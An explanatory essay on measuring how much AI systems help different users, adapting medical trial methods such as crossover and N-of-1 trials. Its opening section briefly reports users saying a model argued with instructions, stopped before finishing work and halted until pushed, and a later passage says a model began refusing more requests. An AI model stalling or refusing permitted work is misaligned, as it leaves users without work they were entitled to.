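# Measuring how the benefit of AI systems differs between users and tasks

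## What uplift means and why users disagree about it

Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with an AI system and what they would achieve without it, or with a stated older system. Researchers measure it in hours saved, in the quality of finished work, or in how many people manage a task at all. Employers want the figure before they pay for a tool, and governments and AI companies increasingly use it to judge whether a model is safe to release. Uplift varies a good deal between people and tasks. A system that speeds one person up can slow another down, or slow the same person down on a different task. Doctors have long seen similar variation with drugs, and most of the methods for dealing with it come from medicine.

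Users disagreed about how much Claude Opus 5 helped them, and this kind of disagreement makes uplift hard to measure. On 24 July 2026, the day Anthropic released the model, Shipper and Parrott (2026) described in *Vibe Check* a frustrating first week with it at their company, Every. They reported that it argued with instructions, stopped before finishing the work and fitted badly with the tools the company had already built. *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, collected reactions from other users. Matt Wigdahl called the model "a fantastic partner" on old user-interface code and had switched to it for nearly everything. A user posting as MakerMatters? complained that on every task it handed the work to agents and immediately stopped until pushed to continue.

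Asking more people does not settle how much AI helps. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of software developers who told the company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in one year. The models improved over that year, so something other than their quality changed the answers. Sincere users can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. Experienced developers whom the research group METR timed in early 2025 took 19% longer with AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) notes that they believed afterwards it had saved them 20%.

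### Two outcomes, one of them never seen

Any person doing any task has two possible results, Y(1) with AI and Y(0) without it. The person's uplift on the task is Y(1) − Y(0), with Y scored so that higher is better. If the outcome is time, uplift is hours saved.

A programmer who has fixed a bug with an assistant cannot go back and fix the same bug afresh without one, so nobody can observe both outcomes. The medical statistician Senn (2017), in *Response quality and variation*, illustrates this by simulating each headache twice, once under placebo and once under paracetamol. Senn then discarded one result from each pair, because a real patient cannot treat the same headache both ways. The discarded result is the counterfactual. A user who says that a model saved ten hours is comparing the outcome they observed with the model, Y(1), to the one they imagine without it, Y(0).

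The size of the measured uplift depends on what the comparison group can use instead of the AI system. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and found that this varied widely. Some studies allow the comparison group only a basic internet search, while others give it human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so even "no AI" is a comparison with some technology.

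The word "uplift" suggests improvement, but the difference it refers to can be zero or negative, so Paskov and colleagues call the name "human uplift study" a misnomer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word: any gain in human performance from AI access, help to bad actors in particular, and, at OpenAI, the improvement of one model over another with no human involved.

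Uplift can also refer to either speed or value. Speed uplift is how much faster people complete given tasks, while value uplift is how much more worthwhile output they produce in the same time. The two differ when people choose different work because they have AI, as some developers told METR (2026) they now do. Anthropic's document on its Mythos Preview model reported a fourfold "productivity uplift" for its staff, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that could mean. On one reading, the company would be indifferent between having the AI and having technical staff who worked four hours for every hour they work now. That is a claim about value, and it is much stronger than the claim that some tasks now take a quarter of the time.

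### Average, conditional and individual effects

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each have a bug to fix and a new module to write. The table gives the hours each job would take with and without AI, though no real study could fill in such a table.

| Person and task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, bug fix | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Ana, new module | 10 | 4 | 6 |
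| Ben, bug fix | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, new module | 12 | 14 | −2 |

The average effect is the mean uplift over all users and tasks in a study. With E standing for "the mean of":

Average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The average in the table is one hour saved per task, which happens to match one of the four rows.

The conditional average effect is the mean uplift among users or tasks that share some measured characteristic X, such as experience or task length. The upright bar means "among those with":

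Conditional average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The uplift is zero for bug fixes and two hours for new modules. An effect modifier is a characteristic, measured before the trial, that is associated with larger or smaller uplift. People often look for effect modifiers informally. In *Ask HN*, svara (2026), tired of comment threads that split into doom and dismissal, asked programmers how AI-assisted coding was going and also asked for their software stack, project type, team size and experience.

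The individual effect is one user's own uplift, averaged over that user's tasks:

Individual effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | user = i]

Ana's uplift is 2.5 hours saved per task, while Ben's is half an hour lost. If Ben buys the tool because of the average uplift, he ends up slower.

An individual effect is still an average. Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024) define it this way for patients in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*. In their basic model, three things determine an outcome at a given moment: the treatment at that moment, a variable U that holds every lasting characteristic of the person, and a noise term for passing events. For a blood-pressure reading, U would include the patient's diet and past illnesses, and the noise might be a thunderstorm. The individual effect is the average effect over the noise, conditional on one person's value of U. So Ana can gain from AI on average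 and still lose an hour on a particular bug.

### What randomisation can recover

People who use AI may be better programmers or have easier work than people who do not, so comparing the two groups would mix those differences with uplift. With random assignment, such as by coin toss, skill, motivation and everything else, measured or not, differ between the groups only by chance. The average outcome in the group with AI is therefore an unbiased estimate of the mean of Y(1) for everybody in the study, and the average outcome in the other group is an unbiased estimate of the mean of Y(0). The difference between them estimates the average effect.

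This works because the mean of a set of differences equals the difference between the two means. The share of users who gain can't be calculated from the two means. Suppose tasks take ten hours on average without AI and nine with it. Those means would be the same whether every user saved an hour or half the users saved four hours and the other half lost two.

In a parallel trial, each person gets one condition. Suppose a coin toss assigns AI to Ana. She averages 3.5 hours a task with it, Ben averages 7.5 without it, and AI appears to save four hours. If the toss goes the other way, Ben averages 8 hours with AI, Ana averages 6 without it, and AI appears to add two hours. The average of the two results is the true figure, one hour saved, but either trial alone would be off by three hours. Randomisation makes the method right on average over the tosses, but a single trial needs many participants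 to get close to the true figure.

A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which Lobentanzer reviews, assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI systems that draft clinical notes, or to their usual practice, with about 24,000 patient visits in each group. One system, Nabla, cut the time physicians spent in notes by 9.5%; the other had no clear effect. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% of those given a tool never used it, so the 9.5% is the average effect of being offered Nabla. That average doesn't show which physicians should keep using it.

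In a crossover trial, each person gets both conditions in random order, on different tasks or in different periods. Ana might fix the bug with AI (3 hours) and write the module unaided (10 hours), an apparent saving of 7 hours. Or she might fix the bug unaided (2 hours) and write the module with AI (4 hours), an apparent loss of 2 hours. The two possible results average to a saving of 2.5 hours, which is her individual effect. Unlike in a parallel trial, Ben's ability doesn't affect the estimate, because each patient "acts as own control" (Senn, 2014). METR has used this design with programmers, randomizing each task separately, and observes that assigning each developer to a single condition would make an effect harder to detect.

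Ana's two possible results, seven and minus two, also show how little we can learn from one comparison per person. In the most common medical crossover, patients receive treatments A and B once each, in the order AB or BA. *Submitted for Your Consideration* explains that this design cannot separate differences in how people respond from other sources of variability. Crossovers also have a problem that parallel trials avoid, called carry-over, in which an effect of one condition lasts into the next. For example, a user may keep a skill picked up from the AI, or a skill may fade while the AI does the work.

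### Four sources of variation

The results of any such study vary for four reasons, and one line can hold them all. With AI equal to 1 when the person has it and 0 otherwise:

Result = user's ability + task's difficulty + AI × (average effect + user's departure from it) + chance

Ability makes some people faster with or without AI, and difficulty makes some tasks slower for everyone. The user's departure from the average effect is the real difference in uplift, and statisticians call variation in it across users a treatment-by-user interaction. Uplift can also differ between tasks, as it does in the table, and a fuller version would include a departure for each task. Chance covers the rest, such as a bad night's sleep, a lucky first guess, or an answer from the model that would have been different on a second try.

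*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) takes a similar approach to analyzing how long people took to evaluate research papers by hand and with an AI agent. Its regression models the logarithm of each session's length with one term for the evaluator's ability, one for the paper's difficulty and one for working by hand. Manual sessions took about 2.11 times as long, and the true ratio was probably higher because only manual sessions reached the study's time limit. The term for working by hand is the same for everyone, so the model assumes that AI speeds up every evaluator by the same proportion, and any real differences in speedup end up in the error term. This is a sensible way to estimate an average from a small study, but it cannot show which evaluators benefited.

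Wigdahl and Every, who reached opposite verdicts on Opus 5, had different tasks and probably different skills. Wigdahl had an old interface to repair, and Every had an elaborate set of existing tools. Each had also seen only a short run of results. These differences, together with chance, could produce opposite reports even if the model's uplift were the same for every user. Only a treatment-by-user interaction would mean that the model suits one of them and not the other, and a single report cannot show such an interaction.

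### The medical parallel and its limits

A drug that works on average may do nothing for a particular patient, or may even harm them. Piccininni and colleagues give this as the main reason for running randomised trials on one person at a time, and add that the patient may be someone the original trial would have excluded. But medical research also gives reason not to assume that people respond differently. *Individual response to treatment* recounts how Horwitz and colleagues used a large heart-attack trial, BHAT, to argue that a treatment with an average benefit may harm some patients. When Senn and Harrell re-analysed the data, they found no more variation between the trial's centres than chance would produce. In *Mastering variation*, Senn (2014) writes that drug companies and regulators are convinced that personal response is strong, but that "nobody knows" whether this is true.

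The same caution applies to AI. Lobentanzer treats varying effects as normal and argues that average figures will misrepresent the benefit to any specific user. The conclusion is plausible, but part of the support for it is weak. One example compares METR's slowdown with a trial in which programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a standard task 56% faster. The trials differed in tools, tasks and participants, so the comparison cannot show that two users would respond differently to the same system on the same work.

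Unlike a drug, an AI system can also change during a trial. Handy (2026), in *Model Drop*, counted four frontier models from Anthropic in under two months, and providers also alter models without changing the name. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the "same exact model" had begun to refuse more requests while the researcher's team was still preparing its experiment. A three-month trial may therefore estimate the effect of a changing mix of models and versions.

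Users also change over time. Another interviewee expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Taking a tablet involves no such learning, so the closest medical comparison is psychotherapy. *Response heterogeneity* points out that repeated crossovers assume a treatment washes out fully before the next period, which may be unreasonable for psychological therapies, and the assumption is no more reasonable for a skill.

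Users in an uplift study also know which condition they are in. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, a trial of four blood-pressure drugs, is double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the investigators know who is on which drug. An uplift study can't blind its users this way, because people can tell whether they are using an AI system. Those who expect the system to help may work differently because of that expectation, and the measured uplift will include that difference. This may not matter to an employer, whose staff will have expectations too, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the model itself contributed.

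## Telling real differences between users from noise

In any trial of an AI system, some of the people who have it finish quickly and others slowly. This difference alone doesn't show that the system helped the quick ones more, because they might have been just as quick without it. Medical researchers often draw this kind of unsupported conclusion about patients, and the statistician Stephen Senn has been arguing against it since the early 2000s.

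### Responders and non-responders

Drug researchers often call a patient a "responder" if a measurement improves by a set amount after treatment, such as a depression score falling by half. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration published a chart of the share of patients for whom various drugs do not work. The figure for asthma drugs was 40%. *Responder despondency* (Senn, 2014) traced the chart to a 2001 paper that drew on a drug handbook, the Physician's Desk Reference, but did not describe its method, so nobody can now check the figures.

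Even with better records, counting responders can mistake measurement noise for a real difference between patients. The FDA has sometimes counted an asthma patient as a responder if the volume of air they can force out in one second rises by 15%. This separates a patient who improves by 14% from one who improves by 16%, though the two could easily change places if a doctor measured them again. Senn once worked on an asthma drug whose average improvement was about 18%. Because that average was above the cutoff, the company could have raised its share of responders just by averaging several readings from each patient.

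*Individual response to treatment* quantifies the error. Suppose one asthma drug beats another by exactly 250 ml in every patient, and doctors regard 200 ml as a worthwhile difference. If a single reading has a standard deviation (SD) of 100 ml, the difference between two readings has an SD of √2 × 100, or 141 ml. Researchers who compared the drugs once in each patient would measure a difference below 200 ml in 36% of patients and call them non-responders, although every patient benefits by the same amount.

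A person can also benefit from a treatment without improving. *Submitted for Your Consideration* describes an invented weight-loss trial in which two people on the treatment end at the weight they started at. Without it, they would have gained half a kilogram, so the treatment helped them exactly as much as it helped everyone else.

The label "responder" can be unstable. *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) describes a trial in which 71 patients took two doses of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 to the higher dose only and eight to the lower dose only. Responding only to the lower dose makes little pharmacological sense, and the most likely explanation is that response varied from one occasion to the next. If the trial had compared two different drugs, researchers might well have announced that each drug suited its own group of patients.

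A company makes the same mistake if it gives its staff an AI assistant and concludes that those who finish their work fastest are the people AI helps.

### The model

The four sources of variation described earlier can be written as a model that statisticians fit to data. For one user on one occasion:

Y = μ + u + (τ + d) × A + e

- Y is the outcome, such as a quality score or the time a task took.
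- μ is the average outcome without AI, over all users.
- u is the user's own departure from that average, and reflects ability.
- A is 1 if the user has AI on this occasion and 0 if not.
- τ is the average effect of AI.
- d is the user's departure from the average effect, so this user's individual effect is τ + d.
- e is the error, which covers chance and the difficulty of the task.

Task difficulty counts as error here because random assignment leaves it to chance which condition gets the hard tasks.

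*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) uses blood pressure to explain the difference between u and d. Some patients have higher blood pressure than others, which is variation in u, a main effect. Some may also respond better to beta-blockers and others to ACE inhibitors, which is variation in d, the treatment-by-user interaction. People who label patients as responders are treating the sum of u, d and e as if it were d.

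### What each design can estimate

A parallel trial estimates τ, but each person's results in the AI group reflect the sum of u and d. Giving each person more tasks reduces the error but doesn't distinguish workers who were already fast from those whom AI made fast.

In a single crossover, subtracting a person's result without AI from their result with it removes μ and u. That leaves τ + d plus the difference between two errors, so d can't be separated from the error. *Individual response to treatment* illustrates this problem with a treatment that works for 700 of 1,000 patients who each try it once. With only one attempt per patient, we can't tell whether the treatment works every time for 70% of patients or 70% of the time for every patient.

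Repeating the comparison can separate real differences from noise. Senn imagines a blood-pressure trial in which every patient completes the crossover twice, taking both drug and placebo each time. If the patients who did well on the drug the first time also do well the second time, the differences between them are real. If the first result doesn't predict the second, the differences were noise. The data from the first crossover alone would be the same in both cases.

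One cycle is too few to tell real differences between patients from error. Araujo and colleagues work through a design with 12 patients and three cycles, each containing one period on each treatment. This gives 36 differences between treatments. Estimating the average effect uses up one of them and estimating how the effect differs between patients uses 11, which leaves 24 for measuring the error. With one cycle there are only 12, and the same estimates use them all. Researchers can then see how much the results vary between patients, but not how much of that variation error alone would produce.

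| Design | What each user contributes | What researchers can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel trial | μ + u + e without AI, or μ + u + τ + d + e with it | The average effect τ |
| Single crossover | τ + d + the difference between two errors | τ, usually more precisely, because u cancels |
| Repeated crossover | Several such differences | τ, the size of the error, and how much d varies between users |

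A trial that randomly assigns each of a person's tasks to a condition, as METR's developer trials do, gives the same kind of information as a repeated crossover if each person does at least two tasks in each condition. When outcomes are noisy, two tasks per condition are far too few.

### A tool that does nothing

Suppose AI makes no difference for any user in a large group, so τ and every user's d are zero. Task times tend to be skewed, with a few very long ones, so analysts usually work with the logarithm of time. In this example, the log times of each user's tasks have an SD of 0.6, so about two-thirds of the tasks take between 0.55 and 1.8 times as long as that user's typical task. That is a modest spread for work such as programming. Each user does 10 tasks with AI and 10 without, in random order, and compares the two averages.

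The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that comparison, is

0.6 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.27

If AI makes no difference to how long any user takes, and each user runs a fair, randomised comparison over 20 tasks, about 95% of users will get a result within two standard errors of the truth. Converted from logarithms back into time, that range runs from about 41% less time with AI to 71% more. About a fifth of users will find that they took at least 20% less time with AI, and another fifth at least 25% more. Forty tasks per condition would halve the standard error, but the range would still run from roughly 24% less time to 31% more.

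One user's 20 tasks therefore say little about that user. Many users' tasks together can still show whether uplift varies. If the tool does nothing for anyone, the users' estimated effects should have an SD of about 0.27. Suppose that researchers instead find an SD of 0.40. Variances add, so they can subtract the part that noise explains:

SD of real effects = √(0.40² − 0.27²) ≈ 0.30

With a real SD of 0.30, a user who benefits one SD more than average takes about 26% less time with AI than the average user on the same work, after adjusting for their different speeds without AI. The subtraction requires a good estimate of the error, which researchers get from the variation among each user's own tasks.

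### Adopting a tool after a bad week

People often pick up a new tool when work is going badly, and this timing alone can make a useless tool look good.

Take a support engineer who resolves 20 tickets in a usual week. One week brings an awkward run of cases and the engineer resolves only 12. Frustrated, the engineer starts using an AI assistant, and the next week resolves 20. That looks like a gain of two-thirds, but 20 was the number to expect anyway. Bad luck had pulled the earlier week down, and there was no reason for it to recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In general, if r is the correlation between one week's result and the next:

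Expected next week = usual + r × (this week − usual)

If some of the trouble carries over and r is 0.25, the engineer should expect 18 tickets, and the useless assistant will still appear to have raised output by half.

The same thing happens in clinics. Senn describes a patient who joins a trial because her blood pressure is above 130/90, takes a drug and later measures 120/80. The drug may have worked, or her usual pressure may be 125/85 and happened to be higher when she joined and lower when she returned. Trials that admit only people with high readings will collect many such patients.

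Regression to the mean also distorts comparisons between users. *Response heterogeneity* points out that the patients with the worst starting scores may appear to improve the most even when every patient's true change is the same. Similarly, a company that ranks its staff by last month's output and then gives everyone an AI assistant should expect the bottom group to show the largest gains, whatever the assistant's effect. The company can separate uplift from regression to the mean by giving the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the bottom group. Both halves will recover from their bad month, and only the difference between their gains is uplift.

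### Comparing the spreads of two groups

Repeated crossover trials are rare, but there are thousands of parallel trials, so researchers have looked in those for indirect evidence that effects vary between people. They compare how spread out the outcomes are in the treated and control groups. A drug that adds the same amount to everyone's score raises the treated group's average without changing its spread, while a drug that adds a lot for some people and nothing for others usually increases the spread too.

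Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, applied this test to 222 placebo-controlled trials with 61,144 patients and 19 drugs. For each comparison, they divided the SD of the depression scores in the drug group by the SD in the placebo group, with a small correction for group size, and pooled the ratios. A ratio above 1 would suggest that the drugs helped some patients more than others. The ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.00) for scores at the end of treatment and 1.00 (0.99 to 1.02) for changes since the start. No single drug stood out. Munkholm and colleagues concluded that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to each patient.

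That is a sensible working assumption, but the test is weaker than the narrow intervals suggest. Antidepressants beat placebo by only about 2 points on a 52-point scale, while patients' final scores have an SD of around 8. If how much a patient benefits is unrelated to how they would have done on placebo, a ratio of 1.02 corresponds to real effects with an SD of 8 × √(1.02² − 1), or about 1.6 points. If those effects also follow a bell curve around the 2-point average, roughly one patient in ten would be worse off on the drug. The interval for final scores leaves less room for this, but even a ratio very close to 1 is compatible with substantial variation in how much patients benefit.

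Effects can also vary without widening the spread at all. Writing Y(0) for the outcome without treatment:

Variance with treatment = variance of Y(0) + variance of d + 2 × covariance of Y(0) and d

The two spreads are equal if d doesn't vary. They are also equal if the covariance of d and Y(0) is exactly minus half the variance of d, which requires that people who would have done well anyway tend to gain less. Munkholm and colleagues mention this second possibility and consider it unlikely. An exact match would be a coincidence, but researchers can't tell it from a near match, and the correlation needed between d and Y(0) can be small. If the SD of d is half the SD of Y(0), a correlation of −0.25 is enough.

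Cortés, González and colleagues (2018), in *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, reviewed parallel trials across medicine and found that in most of them treatment barely changed the variability of outcomes, or even reduced it. They take this as support for assuming a constant effect. That is reasonable for the trials with no change, but a real reduction is evidence against a constant effect, because outcomes can only become less spread out if the treatment changes some people's outcomes more than others'.

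This matters for AI because an assistant could plausibly help weak performers most, narrowing the gap with strong ones. The choice of scale also matters. If AI halves the time every task takes, the spread in hours also halves even though everyone gains in the same proportion, while the spread on a log scale stays the same. An analyst who runs the variance test on AI trials should therefore first decide whether "the same effect" means the same number of hours or the same percentage.

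### Four blood-pressure drugs

The PHYSIC trial in Sweden used the stronger design to test whether people with mildly raised blood pressure differ in which drug works best for them. Each patient was due to take four common drugs one at a time, two of them twice, over six treatment periods of about eight weeks. The order of all six periods was random, with a week of placebo between them. The repeats were essential because, as *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* explains, a patient who took each drug once might do better on one of them due to the season or ordinary day-to-day variation.

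*Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (Sundström, Lind and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomised 280 patients and analysed 1,468 completed treatment periods from 270 of them. The outcome was daytime systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood-pressure numbers, which a portable monitor recorded at the end of each period. Patients' responses to the drugs differed by more than each patient's own variation could explain, and chance alone would produce such differences less than one time in a thousand.

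Only four of the six possible pairs of drugs showed clear variation between patients. These were the pairs that compared lisinopril or candesartan with hydrochlorothiazide or amlodipine. The investigators could rule out large differences between patients for the other two pairs, lisinopril against candesartan and hydrochlorothiazide against amlodipine. The result for lisinopril and candesartan makes sense because both drugs act on the hormone angiotensin.

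Giving every patient their own best drug would lower systolic pressure by an estimated 4.4 mm Hg more than choosing a drug at random. Part of that gain would come from giving everyone lisinopril, the best drug on average. PACE-CME's *Substantial variation in SBP response to common antihypertensive drugs* (2023) puts the gain over prescribing lisinopril to everyone at 3.1 mm Hg. This is the better measure of what personalising adds, since any doctor can prescribe the drug that is best on average. According to The Hospitalist, the investigators estimated that switching to the best drug brings twice the extra reduction of doubling the dose, and over half that of adding a second drug.

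These gains come from a statistical model and assume that doctors know which drug is best for each patient. In the trial, finding this out took 47 to 59 weeks of treatment per person. In an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist, Robert Carey of the University of Virginia called the findings "more theoretical than immediately practical" and noted that few known markers could predict a patient's best drug.

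PHYSIC also compared drugs only with one another, using placebo only between treatments. It therefore shows that the best drug differs between people, but not that any drug fails to work in some of them. An earlier analysis of the spread of results in parallel trials had suggested that patients hardly differ in their response to ACE inhibitors, the class that includes lisinopril. Both findings could be right if the variation lies mostly in how people respond to the other drugs. The closest AI equivalent would be a trial of several models on the same users, but many of the models would be replaced before each person had completed a year of testing.

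### How much variation to expect

Senn accepts that some treatments suit some people better, and he exempts from his criticism cancer research that first sorts patients by a known genetic defect and then tests whether a drug works better in those who have it. He objects to searching for a gene that predicts response before showing that response is a stable trait. Genes are only one of the ways patients differ, so they can't explain more variation in response than exists between patients in total. Similarly, if d hardly varies between users, then experience, age and personality can't predict much about who gains from AI, however large the dataset.

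Variation is useful only if it is real and someone can predict it. *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* lists both requirements, and argues that precision medicine has succeeded mainly where a single identifiable cause, such as a dominant gene, explains the difference. Munkholm and colleagues note that after decades of research on depression, no clinical trait or biological marker guides the choice of antidepressant in practice. *Response heterogeneity* cites a rigorous attempt to predict who would recover on one antidepressant, in which the predictions were right for only about 60% of new patients.

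Supporters of personalised medicine can reply that 60% may still be useful. A patient with depression may take a drug for four to six weeks before learning that it doesn't work, so even a slightly better first choice would spare many people a drug that doesn't help. *Response heterogeneity* also makes this case, alongside its statistical warnings. Supporters can also say that researchers have seldom run trials that could detect personal response, and that PHYSIC was such a trial and did find it. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the lack of evidence as proof that people respond alike, but it does not yet show that patients end up healthier. *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment*, the protocol for the HYPERMARKER trial, cites the 4.4 mm Hg gain but acknowledges that doctors still lack evidence on how to guide personal treatment, particularly as many patients need a combination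 of drugs.

The average is a reasonable starting point for someone who has to decide before such evidence exists. Senn notes that for measures as noisy as pain scores and cholesterol, the average over all patients can predict a patient's result better than a single earlier reading from that patient. A person's own results should get more weight as they accumulate, and shrinkage sets that weight. AI users may well differ more than patients do, since they vary in skill with the tool as well as in their work, but only repeated comparisons can show by how much.

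Users who benefit equally from an AI system may still make different choices about using it. Cortés and colleagues point out that patients who benefit equally from a treatment may still weigh its harms and costs differently. Similarly, two programmers might each save 10% of their time with an assistant, but one could reasonably turn it down because their code is confidential.

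## Running a trial on a single user

A repeated crossover needs many comparisons, but they can all come from one person. A doctor can run one on a single patient by switching treatments back and forth, which gives an estimate of the effect on that patient, τ + d. Doctors call this an N-of-1 trial, where N is the number of participants. A programmer or a lawyer could run the same kind of trial to find out whether an AI system helps with their work.

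### The asthma patient

In the 1980s, Gordon Guyatt and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada were treating a 65-year-old man whose asthma remained uncontrolled on four medicines. They tested two of the four against placebo. The patient kept a diary of his symptoms, and neither he nor Guyatt knew when he was taking the real drug. Theophylline, one of the two, turned out to be causing the man's side effects. Guyatt told the medical magazine Proto (2021) that he and the patient had both suspected the other drug.

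*The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) reports that the patient's symptoms were so much worse on theophylline that he considered the answer clear and ended the trial after two pairs of periods. He stayed off the drug, and his asthma improved even on a lower dose of steroids. Two pairs are weak evidence by themselves, since a drug that did nothing would look worse than placebo in both pairs a quarter of the time. The size of the difference and the lasting improvement are more convincing.

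Doctors had tried parts of this method long before. In 1786 Caleb Parry of Bath reported switching 13 patients back and forth between three varieties of rhubarb, and found that the expensive Turkish kind worked no better as a purgative than the English. Parry didn't use blinding, but Hogben and Sim did in a 1953 trial on one patient, with at least eight periods on each treatment. Hardly any doctors noticed their trial. The design got its name from Guyatt's report, which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1986.

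Guyatt's team then opened a service that ran such trials for other doctors' patients. It completed 57 within two years, and 88% of them gave a definite answer. Mirza and colleagues write that 39% of the doctors changed their treatment plan as a result, but Proto counts 26 doctors, which would be nearer half. Either figure suggests that informal impressions of what was working were often wrong, at least among patients whose doctors were unsure enough to refer them.

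### The procedure

An N-of-1 trial starts with an outcome that matters to the patient and can be measured often, such as a daily pain score. Kravitz and Duan think systematic measurement may well be the most important part of the design (*Conduct and Implementation of Personalized Trials in Research and Practice*, 2022).

The investigator then randomises the order of the treatments. Tossing a coin for each week could produce an order such as AAAABBAA, which gives treatment A six of the eight weeks, including the first four. *A clinician's guide for conducting randomized trials in individual patients* (Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues, 1988) avoids this by grouping the treatment periods into pairs. Each pair contains one period on the drug and one on a matched placebo, in random order.

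Pairs don't fully protect against a steady trend. Suppose a patient with back pain improves by one point a week whatever the treatment. In the order ABAB, A gets weeks 1 and 3 while B gets weeks 2 and 4, so B looks one point better. In the order ABBA, the week numbers for each treatment average 2.5, so the trend cancels. Kravitz and Duan point out that an investigator can therefore choose at random between just ABBA and BAAB. But a patient who guesses the first treatment then also knows the other three.

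A pharmacist can blind both patient and doctor by preparing a placebo that looks like the drug. This separates the drug's effect from the effect of expecting to get better. Kravitz and Duan think blinding is often unnecessary when the only aim is to choose a treatment for one patient, because the patient benefits from both effects. That is reasonable for a short course of treatment, but the effect of expectation may fade, so blinding is still useful before choosing a treatment that will last for years.

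The next element is the washout, a gap between treatments that lets the previous one wear off. For a drug, the length of the gap depends on how fast the body clears the drug. A gap leaves the patient untreated, so some investigators skip it and instead give less weight to measurements from just after a switch. This doesn't work if the drug's effect lasts longer than the treatment periods.

The investigator repeats the pairs and compares the two treatments within each. For pair j:

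Dⱼ = outcome on the treatment − outcome on the comparator

Estimated individual effect = mean of the Dⱼ

Standard error = SD of the Dⱼ ÷ √(number of pairs)

Suppose a patient's pain score is 2, 3 and 1 points lower on the drug in three pairs. The mean difference is 2 points, the SD is 1 and the standard error is 0.58. With only three differences the SD is very uncertain, so a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from 0.5 points worse on the drug to 4.5 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that the drug has no effect, even though the score was lower on the drug in all three pairs. Two more pairs with the same mean and SD would narrow the interval to between 0.8 and 3.2 points better.

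### Autocorrelation and carry-over

A patient who sleeps badly on Monday will often feel worse on Tuesday as well. Statisticians call this resemblance between neighbouring measurements autocorrelation. If r is the correlation between one day and the next, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, then n daily readings carry roughly as much information as

n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, a fortnight of daily readings is worth about five. An analyst who treats them as 14 will report an interval about 40% too narrow. Averaging each period into a single number before comparing, as in the formula for Dⱼ, avoids most of this error. Autocorrelation can even help, because two neighbouring periods often share the same bad patch, which then cancels in their difference.

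Carry-over is harder to remove. If half of a drug's benefit lasts through the following placebo period, comparing the two periods will show only half of the true benefit. Adding more pairs of periods doesn't help, because each pair that starts with the drug has the same bias.

For these reasons doctors use the design only under certain conditions. The illness should be chronic and stable, so that it lasts through several switches and doesn't change much for other reasons. Kravitz and Duan consider long COVID ideal and acute severe COVID unsuitable, since the patient may die before the trial ends. The treatment should also start and stop working quickly. Inhaled levodopa for Parkinson's disease acts within minutes and wears off within hours, while bisphosphonates, a class of osteoporosis drugs, stay in the body far too long. Finally, there should be reason to think that patients respond differently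 to the treatment. If they don't, the average from a parallel trial is enough.

### Whether it improves care

An N-of-1 trial can give the right answer without making the patient any healthier. To test whether patients benefit, researchers have randomised them to either an N-of-1 trial or ordinary care. *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials* (Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), one of the largest of these studies, enrolled 215 people in northern California who had had muscle or joint pain for at least six weeks. With their clinician's help, the 108 people in the N-of-1 group each chose two treatments to compare. A phone app showed them which treatment to use on which days and prompted them daily to report their pain.

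After six months, pain interfered less with daily life in both groups. The N-of-1 group did better by 1.36 points on a scale from 41 to 78, but the 95% interval ran from 2.91 points better to 0.19 worse (P = .09). Patients in the N-of-1 group did report sharing more in decisions about their medication, and 88% said the app could help people like them.

Mirza and Guyatt's commentary on the result called N-of-1 trials a "beautiful idea being vanquished by cruel and ugly evidence". Chapple and Blackston (2019) thought this premature. They objected to treating P = .09 as proof of no benefit and suggested that a one-sided test might have reversed the conclusion. Changing the test after seeing the data would be bad practice, but they are right that the interval leaves room for a modest benefit. It leaves little room for an average benefit above three points.

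McDonald, McGree and Bazzano (2019) offered a better explanation for the result. More than 75% of the N-of-1 patients found neither of their two treatments superior, so they had no reason to change treatment. Some patients also spent only a week or two on each treatment before switching to the other, which may be too short for exercise or acupuncture to work. Kravitz and colleagues accepted in their reply that short periods may have contributed, and said they had not tracked whether patients kept to the superior treatment afterwards.

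Patients often don't follow the results of their own N-of-1 trials. A national service in Australia checked whether patients' treatment still matched the result a year after their trials. It did for about 70% of the trials in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 45% of those in osteoarthritis and 32% of those in nerve pain. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* reports that, among 87 patients who finished their trials in the Californian study, preferences shifted after they saw their results, but not always in the expected direction.

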